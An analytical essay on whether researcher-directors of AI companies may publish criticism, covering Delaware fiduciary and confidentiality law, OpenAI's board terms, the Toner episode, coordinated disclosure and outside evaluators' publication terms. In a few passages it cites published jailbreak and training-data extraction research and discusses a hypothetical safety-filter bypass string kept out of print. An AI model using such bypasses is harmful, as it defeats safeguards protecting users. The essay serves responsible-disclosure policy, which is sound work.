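The Delaware Supreme Court does not appear to have ruled on the case. Instead, the Court of Chancery vacated its own decision under Rule 60 on 29 May 2015. *No Damages Proven for Breach of Fiduciary Duty by Director* (2012) records this in an update and calls it unusual, but gives no reason for it. Fox Rothschild's *Court Vacates Memorandum Opinion Under Rule 60(b)* (2015) explains that the rule allows a court to set aside an opinion in the interests of justice when events beyond a party's control have intervened. A vacated opinion therefore isn't necessarily mistaken, but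 a lawyer couldn't rely on it as good law. The older rulings it quoted do not depend on it, so a cautious director must still consider their stern language about harm but can't treat Noble's defence of dissent as firm authority.

### OpenAI's terms on safety and security

What counts as harm also depends on the company's purpose. The terms of OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring are unusually explicit about this. California and Delaware each set terms before allowing the restructuring, and these cover the duties of directors on both of OpenAI's boards.

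Directors of the nonprofit Foundation owe their duties to the Foundation, its mission and the public. Directors of OpenAI Group must normally balance competing interests, as at any public benefit corporation, but on safety and security the company's charter requires them to consider only the mission, regardless of the effect on stockholders.

The financial interests that the directors have to ignore are large. Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion at the time of the restructuring, according to *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025). If OpenAI Group's board held back a profitable model because the safety tests were incomplete, a stockholder who sued would have to explain why the directors should have considered profits that the charter required them to ignore.

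The phrase "safety and security" is the weak point, because OpenAI has not publicly said how it interprets those words. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to release the contract language that defines the SSC's rights. The phrase surely covers delaying a release over a dangerous flaw. It is less clear whether the phrase covers decisions about how much to spend on safety research or whether a director should publish a paper on testing.

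Most directors sit on both boards, so the same person can owe different duties in each role. On the pay of data labellers, for example, which probably isn't a safety or security issue, a director has to weigh the stockholders' interests when acting for OpenAI Group but not when acting for the Foundation. The terms require directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their duties to each. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to also report how these directors handle actual conflicts, including whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers.

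The two roles can blur in other ways. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the public benefit corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had safety research staff, so it would be unfair to treat his answer as a theory of directors' duties. But a Foundation director who sees overseeing safety as her main job might want to ask him whether he agrees.

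### The same paper at three companies

Suppose the computer scientist publishes her chapter on rushed testing, using only public facts. A bank reads it and cancels a contract worth $40 million a year in profit. The company is embarrassed and starts giving outside testers a month before every launch. Suppose also that rushed testing carried a 2% annual chance of a disaster that would cost the company $5 billion, and that the longer tests cut this to 1%. That reduction is worth $50 million a year to the company. The numbers are invented, and a real director would have only rough guesses.

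At an ordinary company she has to ask how publishing would affect the stockholders. They would gain $50 million a year and lose $40 million, so she could conclude that publishing served them. But she also has to consider sending the board a private memo. If the memo brings about the same change, the stockholders gain the full $50 million and keep the bank's business. Even a memo with a one in four chance of working is worth $12.5 million on average, compared with $10 million for the paper, and she could still publish if it failed. So a director of an ordinary company will usually have to try a private memo first, unless she has good reason to think it would be hopeless or too slow.

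Now suppose the disaster would cost the company only $3 billion, with customers and bystanders bearing the rest of the damage. Longer tests save the company $30 million a year, and publishing leaves stockholders $10 million worse off. At an ordinary company, she should conclude that the paper is against the stockholders' interests. At a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic, she may decide that the damage to everyone else outweighs the $10 million, but she must still take that loss into account. Delaware's statute on these companies protects a director's balancing decision if it is informed, disinterested and not so unreasonable that nobody of sound judgement would approve it. The standard is generous, but the legislature wrote it with the board's decisions in mind, and a director who publishes alone might not be protected.

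A director of a nonprofit whose mission is to benefit all of humanity can also take into account how publishing affects other companies. If three competitors read the chapter and lengthen their own tests, that advances the nonprofit's mission a good deal, though it would do little for an ordinary company. A private memo can't have this effect because the competitors never see it. Much of the benefit that publication adds to a private warning goes to people outside the company, so the case for publishing is strongest when a director owes a duty to those people.

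Even she has to consider the lost contract. The OpenAI Foundation pays for its charitable work from its stake in the company, which Not For Private Gain values at close to $200 billion, and a company short of money may do less safety research. But revenue matters to the Foundation only for what it does for the mission, and $40 million a year is small compared with the risk of a disaster.

At OpenAI Group, what directors owe, and to whom, depends on the decision. When they set the testing period, they must not consider the stockholders' $40 million. If they are asked whether a colleague should publish her chapter, they would first have to decide whether that is a safety question, and the known terms don't settle that.

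She could not pressure the chief executive of any of these companies into giving in to her by calling the bank and urging it not to renew its contract. That would be much too close to what Michael did with Littelfuse.

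## Confidential information and who speaks for the company

Simon Michael was disloyal to Shocking Technologies partly because he told Littelfuse something true that he knew only as a director. A researcher-director can face the same problem without wanting to harm anyone. She may have a correct finding that the public would like to know about, but be unable to publish it because she learned it as a director.

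### Where the duty comes from

According to *Designated Directors* (2020), it is "well-settled law" in Delaware that directors must keep confidential what they learn through their position on the board. Lawyers generally treat this obligation as part of the duty of loyalty, but its exact scope is unclear, as JD Supra's *Practical Tips on Board Confidentiality* explains. Under the broadest version, from the *Corporate Director's Guidebook*, directors keep quiet about everything the company hasn't made public. Moscow, in *Director Confidentiality*, found limited legal authority for such a flat rule. He noted that many disclosures don't harm the company and that companies sometimes consent to them, expressly or by implication. For example, a director who tells her students that the board meets on Tuesdays has broken the Guidebook's rule, but a court would probably not penalize her.

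Written confidentiality agreements with directors are also relatively common, according to Mondaq's *Protecting Privilege in Case of a Dispute with Former Director*, and a code of conduct can serve the same purpose.

A promise of this kind counted against Teno, a director of the life sciences company Illumina and an associate of the investor Carl Icahn. Teno passed confidential board material and legal advice to Icahn's funds, which used them to draft a lawsuit against current and former Illumina directors. In *Icahn Partners LP et al. v. Francis deSouza et al* (2024), the Delaware Court of Chancery judge struck out the allegations that came from this material. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Icahn Partners, LCP v. DeSouza* records that the judge emphasised Teno's agreement to follow Illumina's code of conduct, which prohibited sharing confidential information. The judge did not decide whether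 Teno was personally liable (Hughes Hubbard & Reed, *If you have someone else's stuff, you've gotta give it back*).

Delaware's courts have set no clear rule on what directors may share, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Limits on Sharing Confidential Information with Activists* (2024). But a researcher would find publishing board material harder to justify than sharing it with Icahn's funds, because the funds owned part of Illumina, while publication gives the material to everyone, including competitors.

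At an AI company, the duty of confidentiality surely covers the papers that management sends to the board, such as a summary of a new model's test results. It also covers the board's deliberations, including who wanted to delay a launch and who didn't. Kolter disclosed this kind of information when he testified that the SSC had twice asked for a delay, but he was under oath and had to answer, whereas a director writing for publication can leave such details out. Plans for unreleased products are confidential because a competitor that hears in April about a June launch can bring its own launch forward.

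Legal advice needs the most care. Attorney-client privilege usually lets a company keep its communications with its lawyers out of court, but the company may lose that protection if someone shares the advice. JD Supra's *California And Vice Chancellor Laster Are 180˚ Apart* describes *Coley v. Eskaton*, a 2020 California case in which a nonprofit director breached his duties by giving privileged information to his own lawyer and to the lawyer of the member that had elected him. So a researcher-director who asks her own lawyer to review a draft should be careful about including the general counsel's memo.

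The duty has no clear end date. Information stops being confidential once the company publishes it, so a launch date is no longer secret after the launch, but a lawyer's memo from the same week may stay secret for decades. Resigning probably doesn't change this. In a 2023 case about a former director of FairXchange, the Delaware Court of Chancery treated a company and its directors as joint clients of the company's lawyers. Weil's *Representing a Portfolio Company* quotes the judge describing a former director as someone who "was inside the circle of confidentiality". That helps a former director see papers from her time on the board, but it doesn't entitle her to publish them.

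### Why directors see so much

A company can't easily protect itself by telling an outspoken director less. Jason Kalisman was a director of Morgans Hotel Group and a founder of OTK, its largest stockholder. In March 2013 OTK announced it would nominate its own candidates for the board. The other directors then worked in secret on a deal that would transfer one of the company's best-known hotels to a firm that one of them controlled. The company's lawyer told Kalisman that no transaction was under consideration. Days later he received eleven documents totaling 385 pages for a vote the next afternoon. He lost the vote and sued, and the company refused to let him see its lawyers' advice.

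Laster (2013), in *Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al*, ruled largely in Kalisman's favour. He wrote that a director's right to information is "essentially unfettered in nature" and that a company can't choose which directors receive it. The right extends to legal advice the board received while the director was serving, because the lawyers were advising all the directors together. He reasoned that directors are responsible for managing the company properly and can't do that without knowing what is going on.

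Laster recognised three limits on a director's access to the company's legal advice. A director can agree in advance to see less. The board can openly set up a committee without her, and that committee can take its own confidential advice. Once a director and the company have become opponents, the board can withhold advice about their dispute. Kalisman and Morgans became opponents on the day of the vote. Laster refused to set an earlier date because the other directors had misled Kalisman.

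The directors also argued that Kalisman would use the advice to harm the company. Laster held that this fear did not justify refusing him the advice, because the company could sue him if he misused it. Concrete evidence that he planned to misuse it might have changed the result.

This is why a director's access limits what she can publish. A company can decide what to show a journalist or an outside tester, but it has to show a director nearly everything, so the law controls what she does with the information. If she quotes a board paper in an article, she gives her colleagues the kind of evidence Laster had in mind, and they may well form a committee without her the next time there is a problem with a model. Criticism that uses only public facts shouldn't have that effect, although a nervous board might still exclude her.

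### Management speaks for the company

Boards also try to control who talks in public. Many set out their rules on this in their corporate governance guidelines, a document about how the board works. The New York Stock Exchange requires the companies it lists to post these guidelines online, as O'Hare explains in *Corporate Governance Guidelines* (2022).

Alphabet owns Google, which develops the Gemini models. Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, last revised in January 2026, state, "The Board believes that management speaks for the company." Directors may sometimes communicate with "various constituencies that are involved with the company", but the board expects them to do this "in coordination with management".

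The rule is sensible. If the chief executive tells customers that a model will ship in August and a director tells a reporter it will ship in June, people won't know which date to believe. A board also decides by vote, so one director has no authority to announce the board's position unless the others give it to her.

Alphabet's guidelines don't mention scholarly work. The passage about "constituencies" appears under the heading of communications with stockholders, and its first sentence is about speaking for the company. A professor who criticises Gemini under her own name, and states that the views are hers, isn't speaking for Alphabet. A strict reader could still argue that AI researchers and regulators are "constituencies", so a director would have to coordinate a paper with management. But the board calls the guidelines a flexible framework, "not a set of binding legal obligations".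 A director who ignored them might lose her colleagues' support, but she wouldn't automatically have breached a legal duty.

OpenAI does not appear to have published guidelines of this kind. It may need them soon, because in June 2026 it confidentially submitted a draft registration statement for a stock market listing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Anthropic filed in October to list on Nasdaq (Anthropic, 2026). Companies often rewrite their board rules before listing, so this would be a good time for a researcher on either board to ask for a sentence on research. It could state that directors may publish research under their own names, using public information, without management's permission.

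### What universities let sponsors do

Universities have long dealt with companies that pay for research and want to see the results first. Georgetown, where Toner worked when she co-wrote *Decoding Intentions*, gives sponsors a limited time to review a manuscript. Under the university's *Legal Considerations when reviewing and negotiating an award*, a sponsor can ask the authors to remove its confidential information or to delay publication while it protects its intellectual property, but Georgetown gives it no power to change the findings.

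Kolter's university has similar terms. Carnegie Mellon University (2018) tells sponsors that it "must have the freedom to publish" and gives them up to 30 days to review a paper. Sponsors can also request a delay, typically of no more than 60 days, to file for patents. The university's documents differ on the maximum delay. *Restricted Research* (1988) allows six months for intellectual property, while *Publication Policy* allows 90 days in total. Neither allows a veto. The University of Oregon's *Proprietary Research* policy rules out "veto or censorship authority" but lets sponsors offer comments.

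These policies don't apply to a company that didn't pay for its director's paper, so they give it no right to see the draft. A university's commitment to free publication also doesn't release a director from her duties to the company. The closest rule is in Carnegie Mellon's 1988 policy and covers researchers who see restricted material, including as consultants. It requires them to use "considerable judgment" to keep their research open while protecting the material, which is sound but gives little guidance.

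A board could still borrow the universities' arrangement, which lets the company remove its secrets but not change the author's conclusions. It would give a director less freedom than it gives a professor. Georgetown wants sponsors to label confidential information, or at least to disclose it in circumstances that make its confidentiality reasonably clear. It normally agrees to keep the information secret for at most five years after the contract ends, and never for more than ten. A director learns things in unmarked conversations as well as board papers, and nobody has set a date when her duty to keep them secret ends. If the company could remove everything she learned as a director, it might remove most of the substance of a chapter on safety testing without disputing any of the findings.

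It would help if someone other than management checked the draft for confidential information. Alphabet's board and its committees can hire outside lawyers without management's approval. Such a lawyer could mark the confidential facts and leave the argument alone. If the lawyer also had to name the board paper or meeting each marked fact came from, it would be harder to pass off an embarrassing fact as confidential.

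### Public facts and private knowledge

A paper that cites only public documents can still rely heavily on confidential information from the boardroom. Suppose the computer scientist reads in a board paper that her company's safety filter fails in very long conversations. A week later she finds an old forum post by a user who noticed the same problem, and she cites it. The post is public, but thousands of users post complaints, and she knew this one was right because she had read the board paper.

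A director who uses board papers to choose evidence for her research may well be misusing confidential information. The general rule in *Designated Directors* covers how directors use such information, so avoiding direct quotation isn't necessarily enough. It is hard to predict how a court would treat a scholar's choice of evidence, though, and she can't forget what she has read. She could keep dated notes of the questions she was already working on, and leave the evidence about her own company to a co-author who never sees board papers. She should leave out any evidence the co-author wouldn't have found.

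Altman had a point about criticism from directors, partly because readers may assume that board papers influenced it even if they didn't. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the company is hiding a bad test result, and a professor with no inside knowledge writes that its testing looks weak. The professor would have written this whether or not the result existed, so the reader's estimate should stay at 20%.

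Now a director writes the same sentence. The reader guesses that a director would write it 60% of the time if she had seen a bad result and 15% of the time if she hadn't. By Bayes' rule, the reader's probability that there is a hidden bad result rises from 20% to 0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15), or 50%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a director can start a false rumour without writing anything false or confidential.

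Christiano could have this problem with his forecasts of the risk of losing control of AI. His 4% estimate for the next year came out alongside the news that he was joining the board, so readers had little reason to attribute it to board papers. If he published 8% a year later, people would wonder what he had seen, even if the whole increase came from other companies' published research. They would also wonder why if he stopped publishing estimates. He could reduce the guessing by listing the public results that changed his mind, but readers would still have to trust that the list was complete.

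### Four sentences from a draft

Suppose that the computer scientist's next draft contains four sentences about her company.

She can publish the sentence "The outside testers stated in May that they had six days with the model" as it stands, because the testers' statement is public and readers can check it without relying on her.

The director needs clearance to write "Since July, the company has given its testers thirty days," because the company hasn't announced the change and she knows about it from a memo to the board. She will probably get clearance, since the change reflects well on the company and is of little use to competitors. If the company refuses, she has to cut the sentence, but she can't then write that testers "get" six days, because she knows this is no longer true.

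The claim that six days is too short to find a model's most dangerous failures is the director's professional judgement. She can publish it if she would hold it on the public evidence alone and the paper discloses her board seat. Readers need to know about her duty to the company and her access to its internal documents to decide how much weight to give her opinion. Disclosure won't stop them from guessing at what she has seen, but without it, those who took her for an outsider would have good reason to feel misled when they found out about her seat.

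An independent director can't publish a sentence like "In March, the company's lawyers warned the board that the launch might break a promise to customers." It reveals legal advice and what happened at a board meeting, and publishing it could prevent the company from claiming privilege over the advice if those customers sue. The board could decide to release the advice, but she can't do so alone. Rewording doesn't help, because "the company had reason to doubt that the launch was proper" reveals the same warning. She could compare the launch with the company's published promises, provided that she would have noticed the conflict without the lawyers' warning. If she believes the company broke the law, she should ask a lawyer about reporting it to a regulator, since whistleblower laws protect some reports that she couldn't safely publish in a journal.

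## Whether to go to the board first, and how

Once the computer scientist has taken the confidential sentences out of her draft, she can publish the rest, but she still has to decide whether to tell the board first. The duty of candour requires her to do so only when the board is about to make a decision that depends on what she knows. Otherwise the choice is hers, and it depends mostly on what the company would do with the warning. With two weeks' notice, a company can fix the problem or show her where she is wrong, but it can also try to stop her from publishing.

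### Why a director might tell the board first

The director may have made a mistake in her criticism. METR allows for this possibility in its own assessments of companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, METR first wrote each company a private report, and the companies approved which of their non-public facts it could disclose. It then wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before planned publication, to notify them, not to ask for approval. During that week it made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

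A company's correction can also be wrong. If the head of testing had emailed the computer scientist about the six days without sending the access logs, she would have had only the word of someone whose work she was criticising, and she should then have printed it as his claim.

A warning can also prevent harm if the report reveals a flaw that attackers could use, because the company can repair it before publication. Most security researchers accept this argument, and Kolter's team acted on it before he joined OpenAI's board. But security researchers also know that companies tend to put off repairs when they have no deadline, and they have built a procedure to deal with that.

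The director's colleagues would also rather not learn from a reporter that she has criticised the company. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a sceptical review of Toner's account, quotes The Wall Street Journal's version of her meeting with Altman, in which he told her that she had harmed OpenAI by criticising it "so publicly". This suggests he would have minded private criticism less. WilmerHale made a similar point against Toner's side when it faulted the old board for firing Altman without letting him answer its concerns. If Altman deserved a hearing before his dismissal, it would be odd to deny a company one before a critical report, even though a dismissal does far more damage. Still, courtesy justifies only a short warning, about a week rather than two months.

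A director can also do things that other critics can't. Kolter's committee, the SSC, twice asked OpenAI to delay a model's release. Outside researchers have to negotiate for access to that committee. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms on which Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine OpenAI's alignment tests. The committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes to it. Kolter and Christiano are already members, so either would give up an unusual advantage by publishing before the committee had discussed the problem. Not For Private Gain complained that outsiders couldn't tell whether the committee had done enough when it asked for the delays. That common objection is a good reason to publish afterwards, but not a reason to skip the committee.

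Altman argued that any criticism from a director carries a lot of weight. If so, a director's mistakes also do more damage than an academic's, and she has more reason to check her facts with the company. But the weight of her criticism is also a reason to publish it. People are less likely to ignore a director who says that her company rushes its tests than a professor who says the same.

### Why she might not

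The most common worry is delay. The chair may reply that the safety committee next meets in six weeks. Management might then want a month to look into the matter, and ask for more time because of an upcoming launch. Each request is reasonable, but together they can take half a year. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted fixed deadlines for publishing them because software companies were leaving reported flaws unrepaired for long periods. A director can do the same by stating the publication date in the first message.

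A subtler danger is that she will soften the report. METR says that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its judgement calls. It had a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Toner got into trouble over a passage that compared companies, which an author following METR's approach might never have written.

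METR stands by its conclusions, and cutting a weak and marginal claim is ordinary editing. But a claim can start to look weak and marginal because a company dislikes it, and readers never see what was cut. A director is at greater risk of this misjudgment than METR, since she sees the same people at every board meeting and relies on them for information. She could save a copy of the draft before she sends it, and make later changes only if a co-author with no tie to the company agrees.

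Retaliation is the worry most relevant to the Toner case. In her May 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that people didn't appreciate how scared OpenAI's staff were of opposing Altman, who she said had a history of retaliating against critics. Gwern (2023), a pseudonymous writer on AI, argued days after Altman's firing that Altman had used "an inoffensive page in a paper no one read" as a pretext to try to expel Toner, so that he could fill the board with directors who agreed with him. If Gwern is right, advance notice of the paper would have given Altman his pretext a few weeks earlier.

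*An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* is more sympathetic to Altman. It calls the evidence that he lied to other directors "equivocal" and notes that the anonymous accounts in the press could all have come from Toner and McCauley. That caution was fair in 2024, before the Musk trial, and the later testimony weakens it only a little, because much of that testimony came from the same people. But Gwern's argument requires only that Altman wanted a majority and saw a way to get one, not that he lied, and Altman's side accepts that he tried to remove Toner.

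Even so, Gwern's argument is a poor reason to keep quiet before publishing. A chief executive who wants a pretext to remove the director will have one when the paper comes out. Secrecy keeps him from blocking the paper but does little to protect her seat. She can reduce the risk by writing to all the directors at once instead of relying on the chief executive to pass the message on. It is harder for him to give each director a different account of a message they have all read.

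Scholars also object that readers will trust the work less if the company saw it first. Carnegie Mellon's insistence on the freedom to publish and Transluce's insistence on editorial control both reflect this worry. The director can easily let readers judge for themselves by writing in the paper that the company saw the chapter two weeks before publication, that she corrected one number and that she declined one request.

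The last objection is that the public needs the information. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026) that investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not just their verdicts. Companies mainly learn about each other's safety work from what is public, because it is socially and legally hard for them to share details with competitors in private. Publishing also lets outside scientists help set safety standards. These scientists would be harmed by a catastrophe but have much less to gain than company staff from going faster. Finally, published evidence lets people judge the investigators, because nobody can tell from an opinion alone whether an investigation was any good.

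The same is true of a director. If she tells the public that she raised her concerns and the board dealt with them, she is asking for trust she could have earned by showing the evidence. But Cotra's argument counts against keeping criticism private or needing the board's approval to publish it. It barely applies to giving the board two weeks' notice, because the public still gets everything it would have got anyway.

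### How security researchers do it

Coordinated disclosure is the most developed procedure for telling a company first and the public later. A researcher who finds a flaw sends the company a private report with enough detail to reproduce it. The company confirms receipt, checks whether the flaw is real and starts on a fix. The two sides discuss when to publish, and the researcher then describes the flaw publicly, ideally after users have installed the fix. If the company doesn't answer, the researcher can ask a coordinator to step in.

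One such coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which is part of Kolter's university. Its policy is to publish 45 days after the first report, whether or not the company has a fix ready. CERT/CC can publish earlier if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing an established technical standard. It tells the company about its publication plans.

Project Zero gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Under the policy it introduced in 2021, if a company fixes the flaw in time, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing so that users can install the update. A company that needs slightly longer can ask for 14 extra days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline drops to seven days. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces the affected product and the deadline about a week after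 reporting a flaw, but gives no technical details.

The deadlines seem to work. Schoen (2022), in *A walk through Project Zero metrics*, counted 376 flaws that the team had reported under the standard deadline from 2019 to 2021, of which companies had fixed 93%. The average repair took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. The deadline doesn't explain all of this improvement, since large software companies were also improving their security for other reasons. But the figures show that a company can usually act within three months if it knows that publication is coming.

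AI researchers have borrowed the practice. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found a way to make ChatGPT reveal passages from its training data. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. Zou, Wang and colleagues, including Kolter, described a way to get around models' safeguards in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They told the affected companies before publishing and warned readers that some of the paper's examples might therefore stop working. They also wrote that it was unclear whether anyone could fully fix the underlying weakness.

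That last point is a difficulty for AI in general. Engineers can usually repair a faulty line of code and show that the repair works, but a model's bad behaviour may have no single cause and can return in another form. The flaw may also affect many companies' models, so the researcher may not know whom to tell. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed three changes. Researchers would use a standard form to report AI flaws. Companies would run disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw and would promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. New infrastructure, such as a coordination centre, would pass reports to everyone affected.

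Their proposal is for outsiders, who often have trouble getting a company's attention and may worry about being sued. A director has the opposite problem, because everyone at the company will read her message and many will want to talk her out of it. She should copy the default that security researchers use in coordinated disclosure, which is to publish on the agreed date unless someone gives them a good reason to wait. If she sends the board a critical draft with no date on it, the draft tends to stay unpublished until someone gives a good reason to release it.

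The procedure suits technical flaws because publication can wait for a repair, and both sides can test whether the repair works. If a director's paper argues that governments should set a minimum testing period, keeping it private for ninety days would only delay it.

### The terms that outside evaluators have won

Evaluators who work inside AI companies face a problem closer to a director's, because they want to publish conclusions based on what they saw there. In 2026 several of them negotiated written terms.

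Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish its results. Anthropic can't veto the reports, but it can require narrow redactions, on the grounds that some of the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which shows how much a company can remove without a veto. The report looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It could also state that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them, and it listed important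 evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic to justify the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the missing information could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify, but declined to give the committee the full report. So METR's readers know what it concluded and roughly what is missing, but they can't check the reasoning. This falls well short of what Cotra wanted, but it is much better than a report with invisible cuts, because the committee knew what to ask for.

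In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (an AI testing organisation) and Goodfire (an interpretability company). According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, these organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a useful rule from Apollo's terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

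Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. A director could use the same arrangement for facts like the company's unannounced move to thirty days of testing, which she knows only from a board memo. The company would either confirm the change for publication or let her write that it had declined to confirm the current testing period. She would need the company to agree to the second option in advance, because even "the company declined to confirm" can reveal information.

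Transluce accepted a tighter restriction. It can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the SSC will see those results. The public therefore has to rely on the SSC for the models that the public knows least about.

Critics have focused on what the evaluators can see. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said the evaluators had very narrow access and none of them could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

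By early December Apollo was complaining too. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI called that a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Outsiders can't yet tell who is right, but Apollo was free to complain within three weeks because it had insisted on the right to do so. It called OpenAI's agreement to let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the pilot (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

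Delaware law entitles directors to see nearly everything, but most have no written right to publish anything. A researcher has the most bargaining power just before she joins a board, so she could ask for terms like Apollo's then. She could agree to give the board two weeks' notice of any work that discusses the company and to remove confidential information that an outside lawyer identifies. In return, the company would agree not to remove findings because they are unfavourable and to let her tell readers if redactions affected her conclusions.

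### When the company itself has to give notice

AI companies sometimes have to decide whom to warn about their own discoveries. In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They had found weaknesses in cryptography, the methods that keep messages and payments secure, and had told the US government about them. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

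The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The joint statement announced no pause.

Private notice makes most sense for a finding like this, because the details could help attackers everywhere and replacing a widely used method of encryption can take years. But a warning can also lead to a request for control. In this case, the companies gave the government information, and the agency reportedly asked them to stop working. A director who gives notice should expect something similar on a smaller scale and decide beforehand what she will refuse.

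Secrecy also becomes less useful over time. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). If someone else is likely to find the same flaw within months, a long embargo mainly prevents the people at risk from protecting themselves.

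### A rough test

These considerations fit into a simple inequality. A director should give notice when

q × B > h × d + p × V

The left side is her expected gain from giving notice, where q is the chance that notice produces a fix or a correction and B is the value of that fix or correction. The right side is her expected loss, where h is the harm done by each day of delay, d is the number of days that notice adds, p is the chance that the company suppresses the work, and V is the value of publishing it.

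For example, she might put the chance of a fix at 0.5 and its value at 100, in whatever units she likes. A 30-day delay loses 0.5 a day. Publishing is worth 200, and she puts the chance of suppression at 0.1. The left side is 0.5 × 100 = 50, which is more than the right side, 0.5 × 30 + 0.1 × 200 = 35, so she should tell the board first.

If the chance of suppression is 0.3, the right side rises to 15 + 60 = 75 and she should publish without notice. The answer changes at 0.175, a little over one in six. No director can estimate the risk that precisely, but she can probably tell whether her board would block one critical paper in ten or one in three.

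She also has some control over the delay and the risk of suppression. Giving notice while the paper is with the copy editor adds no delay. A fixed publication date and a co-author outside the company make suppression less likely, but agreeing to let the board approve the paper makes it much more likely. If the test comes out against notice, she should check whether a shorter or firmer notice would pass before deciding against it.

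The test ignores her legal duties, including candour before a board vote, and the risk of retaliation. A director who loses her seat also loses the chance to stop the next bad launch, which could matter more than the paper. The test also treats suppression as all or nothing, when a softened report is more likely than a blocked one. In one respect it undervalues giving the board notice, because it counts the full value of publishing as lost even when the company fixes the problem before suppressing the report.

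Her own bias is another difficulty. After a year of work on the report, she will probably overrate the value of publishing it, while management will underrate it. A colleague with no stake in the paper or the company could give her a better estimate than anyone involved.

### Three complaints and Toner's paper

The computer scientist's report had three complaints, and the test treats them very differently. The numbers that follow are guesses, chosen to be plausible.

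The appendix contains the string of text that switches off the safety filter. The company will almost certainly want to fix this, so the director puts the chance of a fix at 0.9 and its value at 100. Each day of delay subtracts 0.2, because someone else may find the string. She values publishing at 100 and puts the chance of suppression at 0.05. Reporting privately first therefore has an expected benefit of 90, against an expected loss of 23 even with a 90-day wait (18 from delay and 5 from possible suppression). She should report the flaw at once and hold back the appendix. If the company has done nothing after 90 days, she can announce that the filter has an unrepaired flaw without printing the string.

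The decision is closer for the chapter on testing. Her first draft had the number of days wrong, so the chance that notice leads to a useful correction or a change in practice is perhaps 0.4. Either would be worth 50, so the expected gain is 20. Publishing is worth 100 and the chance of suppression is 0.1, an expected loss of 10. That leaves a net gain of 10, but each day of delay loses 0.5 because people are already using the product, so notice makes sense only if it takes less than 20 days. She should give the company two weeks to comment and refuse a request for two months unless it comes with a specific reason.

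She has little to gain from giving the board notice of her recommendation that governments set a minimum testing period. She sees a 0.05 chance that the board will change her mind about something worth 20, for an expected gain of 1. The risk of suppression is 0.01 and publishing is worth 50, for an expected loss of 0.5. That leaves a net gain of 0.5, and each day of delay reduces it by 0.1, so notice stops being worthwhile after five days. A short message the week the paper goes to the printer is enough, and it spares her colleagues a surprise.

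She can publish the chapter and the recommendation in two weeks and hold back only the appendix, which contains the report's most dangerous page, for three months.

*Decoding Intentions* looks most like the recommendation, but it also slightly resembles the testing chapter. Its passages on OpenAI were mainly judgements about public events, so a long delay would have achieved nothing. But OpenAI could have told the authors whether their guess about its safety testing of ChatGPT was right. It would have been better for one of Toner's co-authors to ask, because an answer OpenAI gave to an outside researcher for publication would have been safe to print, while an answer it gave to Toner as a director might have been confidential.

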